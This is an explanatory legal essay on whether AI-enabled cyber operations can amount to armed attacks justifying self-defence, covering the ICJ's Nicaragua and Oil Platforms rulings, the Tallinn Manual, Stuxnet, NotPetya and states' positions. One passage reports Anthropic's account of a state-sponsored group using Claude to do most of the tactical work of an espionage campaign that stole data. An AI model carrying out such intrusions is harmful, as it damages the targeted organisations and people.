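# Can an AI-enabled cyber operation count as an armed attack justifying self-defence?

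## What makes a cyber operation an armed attack

An AI-enabled cyber operation can count as an armed attack, in which case the state that suffers it may respond with force. Most international lawyers judge an operation by whether it killed or injured people or wrecked property, and on what scale. They give little weight to the tools used, so on this view a power station fire caused by software that overrode the safety controls is legally equivalent to one caused by a missile. Lawyers disagree about operations that cause no physical damage but bring a country's banks or power grid to a halt.

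### The Charter and the court

The United Nations Charter of 1945 sets the rules. Article 2(4) forbids members to use or threaten force against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The Charter allows two exceptions. Article 42 lets the Security Council take military action to restore peace, and Article 51 preserves states' right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state may defend itself alone or ask others for help. It must immediately report what it does to the Security Council, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace.

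Article 2(4) refers to "force" and Article 51 to an "armed attack", but the Charter defines neither term. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ruled in 1986 that the two differ, so not every state that suffers unlawful force may respond with force. Nicaragua had brought the case against the United States over American support for the contras, the armed groups fighting its government, and over operations such as the mining of its ports in early 1984. The United States pleaded collective self-defence, claiming to be helping other states in the region. At the time, it was accusing Nicaragua of supplying arms to guerrillas in El Salvador.

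The judges had to decide what counts as an armed attack to rule on that plea. They distinguished "the most grave forms of the use of force", which are armed attacks, from less grave forms, which are not. They held that a state commits an armed attack by sending armed bands over a border if the "scale and effects" of the operation would have made it an armed attack, rather than a "mere frontier incident", had regular troops carried it out. Giving rebels weapons or logistical support is not an armed attack, though it may still be an unlawful use of force or an unlawful intervention.

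A state can therefore suffer unlawful force without gaining the right to respond with force. It may still use retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful steps such as expelling diplomats. It may also take countermeasures, which would be unlawful if the other state had not broken the law first. In extreme cases it may plead necessity, a narrow excuse for a state in grave peril. The United States is the only state that publicly denies this gap between unlawful force and armed attack for cyber operations.

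In its advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (1996) observed that the UN Charter's provisions on force do not mention particular weapons, and concluded that they apply to any use of force, "regardless of the weapons employed". That phrase is now the usual basis for applying the Charter to cyber operations. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, the legal scholar Russell Buchan (2026) takes it to cover AI-enabled weapons too, as long as they produce the required effects.

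The AI-enabled operations Buchan describes range from algorithms that perform specific tasks in predetermined scenarios under human oversight to machine-learning systems that pursue a broad objective in a changing environment, making and carrying out their own decisions without further human input. His example of a clear violation is AI-enabled software that attacks air traffic control and makes aircraft crash. If the state intended the crash and its operation directly caused it, the operation is a violation however autonomous the software was, but harm the state did not intend is a separate and harder problem.

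### The Tallinn Manual's method

Neither of the court's rulings was about computers. In 2009, two years after a wave of hostile cyber operations against Estonia, a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn brought together about twenty scholars and practitioners to work out how existing law applies to such operations. The group's director, Michael Schmitt (2013), published its 95 rules in *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare*, with a commentary that records where the experts disagreed. A second edition in 2017 renumbered the rules on force and self-defence but, according to Schmitt and Pakkam (2024) in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, made "no substantive change" to them (jus ad bellum is the law on resorting to force). The definition of force is now Rule 69 and the rule on armed attack is Rule 71.

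Neither edition of the *Tallinn Manual* is legally binding. The introduction to the second, *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, presents the text purely as the experts' opinion. Governments have still relied on it heavily, and most of the current debate uses its terms.

Under Rule 69, a cyber operation is a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. The experts took "scale and effects" from the Nicaragua judgment, where the court had used it to identify armed attacks, and applied it to the lower threshold of a use of force. An operation that injures or kills people, or damages or destroys objects, is clearly a use of force unless the harm is trivial. For less obvious cases, the experts listed eight factors that they expected governments to weigh.

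| Factor | What makes states more likely to see a use of force |
| --- | --- |
| Severity | Physical harm; failing that, wide, lasting or intense harm to critical national interests |
| Immediacy | Effects that appear quickly and leave no time for a peaceful settlement |
| Directness | A short causal chain between the operation and the harm |
| Invasiveness | Entry into a well-secured system, or one that plainly belongs to a particular state |
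| Measurability | Effects that a government can count, such as the share of servers disabled |
| Military character | A link with military operations |
| State involvement | A clear and close tie between a state and the operation |
| Presumptive legality | Conduct unlike espionage, propaganda or economic pressure, which international law does not forbid as such |

Severity is the only factor that can decide a case by itself. The others work in combination, and the list is not exhaustive. The political climate, the attacker's record and the nature of the target may also count. A deep intrusion that causes a temporary loss of service is unlikely to be a use of force, because the harm is a mere inconvenience. Spying on a heavily protected network is highly invasive, but it is not a use of force either. However, some states might treat a massive operation that cripples an economy as a use of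 force, even though economic pressure is presumptively lawful.

Schmitt had first proposed the approach in a 1999 article, and the experts were careful to describe the factors as influences on states' judgement, not legal criteria. The list helps a government's lawyers guess how other governments will react to an operation, but it cannot by itself establish that the operation was illegal. Two careful readers can apply it to the same facts and reach different conclusions.

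Rule 71 applies the court's test, as the court did, to armed attacks: whether a cyber operation qualifies depends on its scale and effects, which must exceed those of a mere use of force. All the experts accepted that some operations carried out entirely by computer could qualify. They compared them with chemical, biological and radiological attacks, which trigger self-defence without any explosion because of the suffering and death they cause. The experts disagreed about the word "armed". A minority thought it required a weapon, while the majority required only effects like those of a conventional armed attack. Buchan, writing about Article 2(4), keeps the requirement of a weapon but counts cyber and AI-enabled weapons among them, so the two readings will seldom lead to different results in practice.

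The experts agreed that a cyber operation that causes death, injury or physical destruction can be an armed attack, and that intelligence gathering, cyber theft and brief or periodic interruptions of non-essential services are not. But the commentary is inconsistent about how much harm is required. In one paragraph, any force that injures people or damages property is enough. In the next, the law is unclear about how much death, injury or damage an armed attack requires, and elsewhere the harm has to be "significant". The court's distinction between an armed attack and a frontier incident has not settled the threshold. Critics such as the Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein would exclude only inconsequential acts, and the court indicated in its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment that an attack on a single military platform might suffice. It seems safest to say that deaths and serious physical damage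 qualify and that one ruined server probably does not.

The experts also agree that every reasonably foreseeable consequence counts. If an operation disables a water purification plant, the illness and death of people who drink the contaminated water count, even though the code only affected a control system. The experts would also add up incidents that each fall below the threshold, provided that the incidents are related and that convincing evidence ties them to one originator or to several acting in concert. Lawyers call this the accumulation of events. It could matter a great deal for cyber operations, which often come as long campaigns of individually minor intrusions.

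The experts disagreed most about operations that cause no physical harm. Their test case was a cyber operation against a major stock exchange that makes the market crash. Some would not call it an armed attack, because they did not accept that financial loss is damage in the relevant sense. Others thought the catastrophic consequences were enough, and by the same reasoning would include an operation that severely disrupts critical infrastructure without physically damaging it. The disagreement matters in practice because, as Schmitt and Pakkam point out, a hostile cyber operation is more likely to cause loss of function than physical damage.

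History partly supports the stricter camp. States rejected a proposal to treat economic coercion as force at the San Francisco conference in 1945, and rejected the idea again when the General Assembly was preparing its 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states. But economic coercion ordinarily means measures such as trade embargoes, which work slowly and through markets. Code that wipes a national payment system is much closer to sabotage, so those decisions do not obviously rule out treating it as force.

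Some scholars have sought a middle position. Dinstein doubts that purely financial losses could ever be an armed attack, but finds the case clearer if the victim's whole economic infrastructure is close to collapse. Terry Gill and Kinga Tibori-Szabó, whose proposal Schmitt and Pakkam quote, would count an operation without immediate physical harm as an armed attack if it is hard to reverse, is attributable to a state or an organised armed group, and prevents the victim state from performing essential functions for a prolonged period or is clearly meant to. Their test usefully includes duration and repair, which the phrase "scale and effects" leaves open. A government would still have to guess in the first hours of a blackout, before it knows how long the blackout will last.

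### Limits on the reply

Even after a clear armed attack, customary law allows the victim to use only force that is necessary and proportionate. The International Court of Justice confirmed in 1996 that both conditions apply whatever the means of force.

*Necessity* means that measures short of force would not be enough to stop or repel the attack. If a firewall would reliably and completely defeat a cyber operation, a forcible reply is unlawful, whether cyber or conventional. The Tallinn experts judge necessity by what was reasonable from the victim's perspective at the time, so a state that strikes back at an attacker who has secretly decided to stop has still acted lawfully.

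*Proportionality* limits the scale, scope, duration and intensity of the response to what is required to end the attack. The response need not take the same form as the attack or match it in size. If the attacker has few computers worth disabling, conventional force may be the only effective response, and the victim may then use only as much as is needed to make the attacker stop.

A further question is *imminence*, or how close an attack must be before the victim may act first. The court expressly took no view on this in 1986. The traditional formula comes from Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, who wrote in 1842 about a British raid on American territory and required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Most of the Tallinn experts preferred a looser standard, under which a state may act once the attacker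 is clearly committed to an armed attack and the victim will lose its last chance of an effective defence by waiting, even if the attack is some way off.

They illustrated this with a state that learns beyond doubt that another state will blow up its main oil pipeline within two weeks by using the pipeline's microcontrollers to raise the pressure. The threatened state cannot patch the system because it does not know which flaw the attackers will exploit, but it does know where and when they will meet. If nothing less forceful would work, it may strike them there.

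Hidden code is harder to classify. A logic bomb, which goes off by itself when certain conditions arise, is an imminent attack if those conditions are likely to occur. Malware that waits for a remote command is not, so long as the intruder is only acquiring the ability to attack later. A defender who finds dormant code in a power grid can read the code without learning what the intruder intends. The experts conceded that the distinction will often be hard to draw in practice, and settled for asking whether the victim's assessment was reasonable. States also disagree about whether anticipatory self-defence exists and, if it does, how far it extends.

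The right of self-defence can also expire. After an attack is over, force is lawful only while it is still defensive rather than retaliatory, a requirement the experts call immediacy. In their view, the victim may take time to identify the attacker and prepare a response, and may treat repeated waves of attacks as one campaign if more are likely.

### Past incidents

The 2007 operations against Estonia, which came mostly from Russian territory, prompted much talk of "cyber war". But neither Estonia nor other states publicly called them an armed attack, and the Tallinn experts agreed that they fell below the threshold.

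Stuxnet is a much closer case. This self-replicating worm, discovered in 2010, attacked the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated late that year that it might have destroyed about 1,000 of them. Salon's *Stuxnet attack was "act of force," say NATO researchers* (2013) reported that the worm was estimated to have delayed the Iranian programme by three years and that the United States and Israel were believed to have created it. Neither government has officially accepted responsibility.

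Most of the Rule 69 factors support treating Stuxnet as a use of force. The worm broke centrifuges directly by interfering with their speed, it penetrated a closely guarded site, and inspectors could count the missing machines. Only immediacy is weak, since the damage built up over months. Schmitt told The Washington Times (2013) that the experts unanimously regarded Stuxnet as an act of force but were divided on whether it was an armed attack. According to the manual, some of them thought it had reached the armed attack threshold, unless anticipatory self-defence could justify it.

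That division suggests that some experts required more than damage to property, or at least were unwilling to commit themselves on a case with no reported deaths and a single industrial target. Under one paragraph of the commentary, damage to property is enough, and by that standard a thousand wrecked centrifuges should have settled the question.

Classifying Stuxnet as an armed attack would not have helped Iran much. The Tallinn Manual uses Stuxnet as its example of an operation whose cause and author may not be identified until long after the damage. By then, a forcible response would count as retaliation rather than self-defence, unless the victim could reasonably expect further operations. In November 2010 Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that hostile software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, but Iran did not claim a right to use force in self-defence.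 According to the manual, as of 2012 the international community had not publicly and unambiguously treated any cyber incident as an armed attack.

NotPetya, five years later, tests the other half of the method because it caused enormous harm but almost no physical damage. The malware spread on 27 June 2017 through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no working way to recover their files. It hit Ukrainian ministries, banks and companies, then spread to multinational firms. The chairman of the shipping company Maersk said staff had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. In February 2018 the British and American governments attributed the operation to the Russian military, and Russia denied responsibility. The White House put the damage in the billions of dollars, and Tom Bossert, its former homeland security adviser, later confirmed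 an estimate of $10 billion.

Experts who require injury or physical damage would not count NotPetya as an armed attack, however large the financial loss. Those who look at the extent of the consequences could more easily count it, because the harm was immediate, measurable and very large. It would probably still not qualify under Gill and Tibori-Szabó's proposal, because the Ukrainian state did not lose its essential functions for long, although the lost data could not be recovered. Private companies in many countries outside Ukraine also bore much of the financial loss, so no single state suffered close to the full 10 billion.

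The governments that blamed Russia for NotPetya avoided calling it an armed attack. The White House called it "reckless and indiscriminate" and a "cyber-attack", a word that ordinarily covers anything from a stolen password upwards and does not invoke Article 51. It promised international consequences, and in March 2018 the US Treasury cited NotPetya when it imposed sanctions on Russian military intelligence, which a state can do without having suffered an armed attack.

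## Where governments, NATO and the United Nations stand

Most governments that have addressed the question accept that a cyber operation can be an armed attack. *Self-defence*, part of an online collection kept by CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited centre in Tallinn, quotes official statements by 22 states, all of which accept this. They disagree about how much harm, and what kind, an operation must cause to qualify. A smaller group of states, of which Russia is the most active, objects to invoking self-defence in cyberspace before states have negotiated a treaty.

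### The gap between force and armed attack

Harold Koh, then legal adviser to the US State Department, set out the American view in 2012. He said that the right of self-defence "potentially applies against any illegal use of force", and that deadly force does not have to reach any threshold to count as an armed attack. He acknowledged that other countries disagreed. The American view therefore allows some forcible response in cases where most other governments would allow none. Koh also said that any response must be necessary and proportionate, so a cyber operation that destroyed a server would not automatically justify an air strike.

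The 2021 American statement is more reserved. It says that cyber activities may trigger self-defence "in certain circumstances" if they amount to an actual or imminent armed attack, and it advises states to consider first whether defensive measures short of force would stop the attack. It does not repeat Koh's point about the threshold. CCDCOE still treats the United States as an outlier, citing the Pentagon's 2015 *Law of War Manual*.

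Most states that have taken a position keep the distinction the International Court of Justice drew in 1986 between armed attacks and less serious uses of force. France said in 2019 that a use of force may fall short of an armed attack if its effects are limited or reversible, and Denmark expressly endorsed the distinction in 2023. Finland argued that lawyers should preserve the distinction for cyber operations because the UN Charter exists to prevent escalation. Brazil argued that states should read self-defence narrowly because it is an exception to a general ban on force. The African Union also supported the distinction in a 2024 common position adopted by its Peace and Security Council.

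The United Kingdom shares the majority view, though more by implication than by explicit statement. In 2018 its Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, tied self-defence to cyber operations that cause or imminently threaten "death and destruction on an equivalent scale to an armed attack". One of his examples was an operation that kills many people by interfering with a nuclear reactor. He also suggested that an operation against essential medical services might qualify. In 2021 the Foreign Office restated the test as scale and effects equivalent to those of a conventional armed attack, and named destruction of property, injury and death as factors that governments may consider. A 2022 speech by the Attorney General focused on unlawful intervention, meaning coercive interference in another state's affairs, rather than on the armed attack threshold.

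None of these governments has set a numerical threshold. Switzerland said that there are no binding quantitative or qualitative guidelines, and Finland thought a precise figure impossible. In 2021, Germany called the assessment "a political decision taken in the framework of international law", which depends on the strategic context as well as on technical evidence. It added that the victim has limited discretion, because it must explain its decision to the Security Council in terms that others can follow.

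### Harm without physical damage

Many governments are more willing to call a non-physical operation a use of force than an armed attack. CCDCOE's *Use of force* lists France, the Netherlands and Norway among the states that accept that an operation without physical effects can be a use of force. A broader definition of force does not by itself widen the right of self-defence if a government holds that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. Some governments, including the United States, reject that distinction, so on their view any broadening of "force" also broadens the cases in which a victim may use force in reply.

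| Position | Could an operation without physical damage be a use of force? | Could it be an armed attack? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| France (2019) | Yes, depending on the target, the depth of the intrusion, the attacker's military links and other factors | Apparently yes, if the economic damage is considerable |
| Netherlands (2019) | Possibly | No international consensus |
| New Zealand (2020) | Possibly, if it significantly damages the functioning of the state | Only if its effects match those of a conventional armed attack |
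| Norway (2021) | Possibly, for example through sabotage of the power grid or the banks | Possibly, if it severely disables critical infrastructure or state functions |
| African Union | Possibly, if it permanently disables critical infrastructure | Case by case, according to scale and effects |

France has taken the broadest view of what counts as a use of force. Its defence ministry said that breaking into military systems to weaken French defences could count, as could financing or training people to carry out cyber attacks on France. The ministry set a higher threshold for an armed attack, but still listed "considerable physical or economic damage" as an alternative to substantial loss of life. Its main example is a failure of critical infrastructure that could paralyse large parts of the country, cause technological or ecological disasters "and claim numerous victims", so it is hard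 to tell whether paralysis would be enough if nobody died.

The Dutch government accepted that a cyber operation can be an armed attack if its consequences are comparable to the deaths and destruction caused by a conventional one, but it found no consensus on operations whose consequences are very serious but not physical. Norway's position is broader, since it would also consider an operation that disables essential infrastructure without physically damaging it, but its only specific example of an armed attack was a cyber operation that makes an aircraft crash.

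Germany and Denmark focused more on physical harm in discussing armed attack. Germany endorsed the Tallinn Manual's rule and named physical destruction, injury, death and serious territorial incursions as relevant factors. Denmark's two examples were planes crashing after an operation disables air traffic control, and serious physical damage from interference with a power station. Neither government expressly excluded other kinds of harm. Finland came close to excluding them, saying that the attack "must have caused death, injury or substantial material damage", but it left open whether the collapse of a financial system could qualify.

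In 2023, Ireland said that a cyber operation would reach the threshold of an armed attack only in exceptional circumstances, but that loss of function alone could conceivably do so if the scale and effects were comparable to those of a conventional attack. Singapore said in 2021 that a targeted cyber operation causing a "sustained and long-term outage" of its critical infrastructure might be an armed attack, even if nothing is destroyed. This position is understandable for a small city-state that depends on a few ports, power stations and networks.

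The common African position gives more detail than most national positions on how to assess whether an operation is an armed attack. It measures scale by the duration of the attack, the nature and location of the targets and the types of weapons used, and effects by the extent of the damage. It also requires a government that alleges an armed attack to substantiate its assessment thoroughly. The African Union did not say whether "damage" here includes a loss of function. Its examples of non-physical harm, such as permanently disabling critical infrastructure or deactivating a missile defence system, appear only in the discussion of force.

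Costa Rica's 2023 position also compared the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of a conventional armed attack. Its delegate told a UN meeting in July 2026 that loss of functionality can have legal significance, but he or she was discussing sovereignty and non-intervention, so the remark does not show that Costa Rica shares Singapore's view of armed attack.

It is uncertain how much weight these statements deserve, because customary law needs state practice as well as declared legal opinion, and there is very little practice. France observed in 2019 that no state had classified a cyber attack against itself as an armed attack. As of 2022, according to the CCDCOE, no victim of a non-destructive operation against critical infrastructure had even called it a use of force. The broader positions are best read as warnings about what a government might claim after a catastrophe, and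 they do not show that other governments would accept the claim.

### Who can attack, and how early a victim may act

Governments also disagree about whether an attack must be attributable to a state to trigger self-defence. France, Brazil, Costa Rica and the African Union hold that it must, although France accepts that practice may change. The United States, Germany, Denmark, Poland and others allow self-defence against armed groups that act without a state behind them as well. Brazil also argued that, because it is so hard to identify the author of a cyber operation, other states may be unable to check whether a government is abusing the right.

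Governments also differ on self-defence against imminent attacks. Australia quoted a 2017 speech by George Brandis, then its Attorney-General, who imagined a cyber operation that kills on a large scale and can be launched "in a split-second". He asked whether the law could really forbid the victim to act before the launch. Brazil accepts self-defence against an imminent attack but rejects "preventive" self-defence against a more distant danger, and France draws much the same line. The African Union said the matter was controversial and needed further study, pointing out that Article 51 refers to a case in which an armed attack "occurs".

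### The case for a treaty first

Russia accepts that the Charter's general principles apply to cyberspace. In a statement to a UN expert group, Russia (2021) listed the ban on force, sovereign equality and the peaceful settlement of disputes among these principles, but not self-defence. It said that states should not apply existing law automatically or by "simple extrapolation", because people can act anonymously online.

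Russia's ambassador to the UN, Vassily Nebenzia, had been blunter the year before. In *Statement by Vassily Nebenzia, Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*, he accused certain countries of using international law to justify sanctions and even force. He rejected "preventive military cyber strikes", which he said rested on a flawed reading of an "alleged right" to self-defence. He thought conflict in cyberspace should be prevented rather than regulated.

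Russian diplomats have since added more specific reasons. Irina Tyazhlova told a UN working group in late 2023 that there are no agreed criteria for classifying computer attacks as armed attacks and no universal method of identifying the culprits (*Statement by Representative of the Russian Federation Ms.Irina Tyazhlova*). An attacker could therefore plant evidence against an innocent state and provoke a disproportionate reply. In *How international law applies to the use of ICTs by States* (2024), the Russian Mission to the UN also cited hidden functions in hardware and software and the use of the same technology for civilian and military purposes. It concluded that only new, binding rules could fill the gaps.

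Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria sent the UN Secretary-General an outline of such a treaty (UN, *Letter dated 15 May 2023 from the Permanent Representatives*, 2023). Under Russia's *Updated Concept of the Convention of the United Nations*, states would not threaten or use force against each other's information infrastructure and would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. They could not blame a state solely because an operation came from its territory and would have to substantiate their accusations.

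The outline never mentions self-defence and has no criteria for identifying an armed attack, although Russia's main complaints include the lack of such criteria. It would require stronger proof for accusations but does not specify what a victim may do once it has that proof. Accepting that the Charter's ban on force applies in cyberspace is also hard to reconcile with doubting that its exception for self-defence applies there. Russia's worry about false evidence is more persuasive, but any covert attack raises that problem, and it is a better argument for a demanding standard of proof than for suspending the right to self-defence.

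China's reasoning is similar, but it puts more emphasis on the possible effects of the legal debate itself. According to the research project EU Cyber Direct, Chinese officials hold that how self-defence law applies remains unclear without international consensus, and that too much attention to the law on resorting to force undermines stability. In July 2026 China's delegate told a UN meeting that states should uphold the Charter's ban on force, refrain from cyber aggression and discuss a new legal instrument. The UN's transcript of that meeting, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), records China calling the Russian proposal "a very good basis for discussion".

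Cuba has made the most direct objection. When a UN expert group ended without a report in 2017, Cuba's representative refused to equate the malicious use of computers with an armed attack under Article 51. It feared that doing so would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations and favour the strongest states. Cuba repeated the argument in July 2026, adding that cyber operations lack the physical characteristics of an armed attack and that no impartial international body exists to establish where they come from.

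Cuba's point about physical characteristics is hard to reconcile with the court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, or with Stuxnet's destruction of centrifuges. Its fear of abuse is harder to dismiss, because usually only states with advanced technical intelligence can investigate a sophisticated operation, and they may not publish what they know.

A state can support a new treaty and still claim a right of self-defence in the meantime. Iran's delegate argued in July 2026 that the new UN convention on cybercrime proved that existing law was insufficient. But in 2020 Iran's armed forces had reserved a right of self-defence against cyber operations on vital infrastructure that reach the gravity of a conventional armed attack. The convention is also weak evidence for the delegate's argument, because it deals with criminals and police cooperation, and a need for rules on those subjects does not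 show that the UN Charter fails to govern force between states.

Most of the other speakers recorded by the UN saw no need to begin treaty negotiations now. Ukraine, which opposed new rules, said that Article 51 applies whatever the means of attack. Ireland saw gaps in states' shared understanding of the law but no evidence of significant gaps in the law itself. Kiribati, which had sent three people to the session, said that three years of negotiating the cybercrime convention had taken up nearly all its capacity without making its networks any safer. It wanted help understanding the existing rules before it took on another treaty. Brazil saw no contradiction between applying the existing law and eventually adding to it.

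### What the UN talks have agreed

These disagreements explain why two decades of UN negotiations have produced so little on armed attack. Small groups of governmental experts did most of the early work. In 2013 one group agreed that international law, and the Charter in particular, applies to states' use of information technology. The 2015 group listed the ban on force among the relevant principles. The next group, with 25 members, failed in 2017. Diplo's *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations* (2025) attributes the failure in particular to disagreement over how states may respond to cyber attacks, including the right of self-defence.

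A sixth group succeeded in adopting its report by consensus on 28 May 2021, according to a UN document. *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026), a chapter published by the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that on the disputed point the experts referred to states' "inherent right to take measures consistent with international law" and recognised in the Charter. "Inherent right" is Article 51's phrase, but the experts wrote "measures" instead of "self-defence". A government that claims self-defence can therefore read the passage as support, while its opponents can point out that the word is missing. The group also agreed that the law governing the conduct of war applies only in armed conflict.

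The UN then continued its talks in an open-ended working group, which all member states could join and which met from 2021 to 2025. Gronke and Steinbrecher found two main camps in its legal debates. One regarded existing law as sufficient and wanted to work out how it applies, while the other wanted new binding rules for the special features of cyberspace. Some governments, such as Brazil and the Philippines, thought that working out how existing law applies might lead to new binding rules.

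The final report, OEWG (2025), again confirmed that the Charter applies, but it did not settle when a cyber operation becomes an armed attack. States acknowledged in the report that the group had addressed its mandate "in a balanced manner", but several governments were disappointed with the report's legal content. Brazil later remarked that the UN's consensus reports reflected the richness of the debate less on law than on any other subject. Switzerland, speaking for 33 states, regretted that the final text had dropped explicit language on the law of war.

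According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, the General Assembly endorsed the report and the plan for a permanent successor, called the Global Mechanism, in resolution 80/16.

The mechanism works in five-year cycles, with one plenary week and one week of thematic discussions each year, according to the digital rights organisation GPD (2026). El Salvador chairs it for the first two years. The first substantive plenary took place in July 2026, and the thematic groups are due to meet from 7 December.

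Self-defence may get more attention in the mechanism than before. In July, Switzerland, speaking for 33 states, asked the mechanism to take up the ban on the use of force and Article 51 as one of five legal topics, and to work through realistic scenarios such as attacks on hospitals, water systems and energy networks. At the same meeting, the European Union said over 100 states had published legal positions on cyberspace, individually or through a regional body. But the mandate also allows states to discuss additional binding obligations, which Russia, China and Iran intend to do. States seem unlikely to agree on a definition of armed attack while the mechanism depends on consensus.

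### NATO and Article 5

NATO's position depends on the same undefined term, "armed attack". Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, the allies treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each ally then takes the action it considers necessary, which may include armed force, exercising the right of self-defence recognised by Article 51 of the UN Charter.

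NATO members declared at their 2014 Wales summit that cyber defence is part of collective defence. According to Poland's 2022 position, quoted by CCDCOE, they reasoned that a cyber attack could harm a modern society as much as a conventional attack. They left the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, to decide case by case whether a cyber attack would lead them to invoke Article 5. In 2021 they added that a series of significant malicious cyber activities might also qualify.

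NATO cannot give its members a wider right to use force than the UN Charter does. If an operation is not an armed attack under Article 51, the allies cannot make a forcible reply lawful by agreeing to it, though they may still impose sanctions or help the victim repair its networks. The allies also differ on what counts as an armed attack, and deciding case by case does not resolve those differences. The North Atlantic Council decides by consensus, so a French government that regards massive economic damage as sufficient would have to persuade allies that look for death or physical destruction. If it failed, individual allies could still defend the victim at its request if the conditions for collective self-defence were met.

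### Artificial intelligence in the official texts

Governments have worked out almost all of these positions without reference to AI. Neither the statements on self-defence that CCDCOE quotes nor the common African position mentions it. In the July 2026 debate transcribed by the UN, no delegation applied the rules on force to AI-enabled operations. Elsewhere that week, according to CADE's *Access Now urges UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026), the campaign group Access Now asked the mechanism to address AI-related cybersecurity risks.

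The General Assembly addressed military AI separately in resolution 79/239 of December 2024, which affirms that international law, including the Charter, applies to AI in the military domain throughout a system's life cycle. This confirms for military AI what the court had said about weapons in general. The resolution does not specify when an AI-enabled cyber operation becomes an armed attack, and it has no special test for harm caused by a system that chose its own steps. Although the resolution covers only the military domain and intelligence agencies carry out many cyber operations, the Charter binds a state whichever of its agencies acts.

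## Whether using AI changes the test

The international lawyer Katie Johnston argues that using AI does not change the test for an armed attack, even when the system is fully autonomous. Her article *Artificial Intelligence and the "Armed Attack" Threshold in International Law* appeared in the International Law Studies volume *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026).

Johnston describes AI as a means of deciding to use force, or of supplying the reasons on which people base that decision. In her view, how or why a state reached its decision is irrelevant under the law on resorting to force, unlike under the law on conduct during war. The definition of an armed attack also contains no element of fault or intention, so it does not matter whether a person or a machine started an operation, or whether either was mistaken. The test depends only on scale and effects, which the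 mere use of AI does not change. She would leave many of the remaining problems to other rules, notably those on attribution, and thinks it would be wrong to alter the armed attack test in anticipation.

Her first premise fits a system that advises a general better than it fits an agent that breaks into a network, because the agent carries out the attack as well as making decisions. This barely weakens her conclusion, since the Charter's rules on force apply whatever the weapon. AI may also make an operation much larger. If an agent disables fifty substations where human hackers would have managed five, the legal assessment depends on the loss of fifty substations, not on the use of AI.

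Experts at a November 2025 workshop were less united. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), some participants thought AI changes cyber operations in degree but not in kind, because the range of possible effects stays the same. Others replied that the technology is changing too fast for firm conclusions, and that the number of operations may soon exceed what states can defend against.

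A spying campaign from 2025 supports Johnston on the question of gravity. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored used the company's model Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to breaking in. The group succeeded in a handful of cases and stole data, but Anthropic reported no destruction. Espionage of this kind is not an armed attack, and it would not have been one even if the AI had done all the work.

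### Whether the attacker must intend the harm

Johnston's premise about intention is more open to challenge. In the 1986 Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice said it could not decide whether some Nicaraguan incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica were an armed attack, because it knew too little about their circumstances or "possible motivations". Motives would not have mattered if the court had considered only scale and effects.

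In *Oil Platforms (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)* (2003), the International Court of Justice went further and rejected an American claim of self-defence. During the Iran–Iraq war, the United States had destroyed Iranian oil platforms after a missile hit an American-flagged tanker in Kuwaiti waters and a mine damaged an American warship. It also cited several earlier incidents. The court observed that the missile, allegedly fired from more than 100 kilometres away, could not have been aimed at that particular tanker, only programmed to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters. It also found no proof that a mine that struck another ship was laid with the "specific intention of harming that ship" or other American vessels.

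An AI agent that chooses its own target closely resembles a missile that finds its own. The court was probably asking only whether Iran had attacked the United States or shipping in general, not whether Iran meant any harm, since anyone who lays mines in a shipping lane means to damage ships. Still, a government accused of an armed attack would certainly quote the court's phrase to argue that a state must intend to hit its particular victim. On that reading, an attacker could avoid the label of armed attack by letting software choose the victim, so Johnston's premise is less settled than she suggests.

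The Tallinn experts discussed a case much closer to the AI problem, which Schmitt records in the first edition of their manual. In it, a state spies on another's computers and unexpectedly causes significant damage to its cyber infrastructure. The majority held that intention is irrelevant and that only scale and effects matter. Some experts did not consider the operation an armed attack, though they accepted that the victim could take measures against the harmful effects. The majority added that the necessity requirement would be a significant hurdle to any forcible response. The majority took the same approach to harm that spills over into a third country, which could be an armed attack on that country even if the original operation was not an armed attack on its intended target.

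### Force that nobody intended

Buchan analyses unintended harm in more detail, but for the ban on force in Article 2(4), not for armed attack. He reports that most writers on the subject think a state breaks the ban only if it acts intentionally. Those who have looked closely, such as Christian Henderson and Olivier Corten, generally require hostile intent, meaning an intention to use force against the state that suffers it. On their view, a spying operation that accidentally wipes a ministry's data is not a use of force, and a strike that hits the wrong country is not a use of force against that country.

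They argue partly from related rules. In the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, a forerunner of Article 2(4), states renounced war as an instrument of national policy, and a state does not adopt a policy by accident. A threat of force, which Article 2(4) also forbids, requires intention. So does unlawful intervention, since it is hard to coerce someone unintentionally. Buchan replies that the Charter was deliberately written to forbid more than the Pact did, that threatening force and using it are separate wrongs, and that force concerns violence, which need not coerce anyone.

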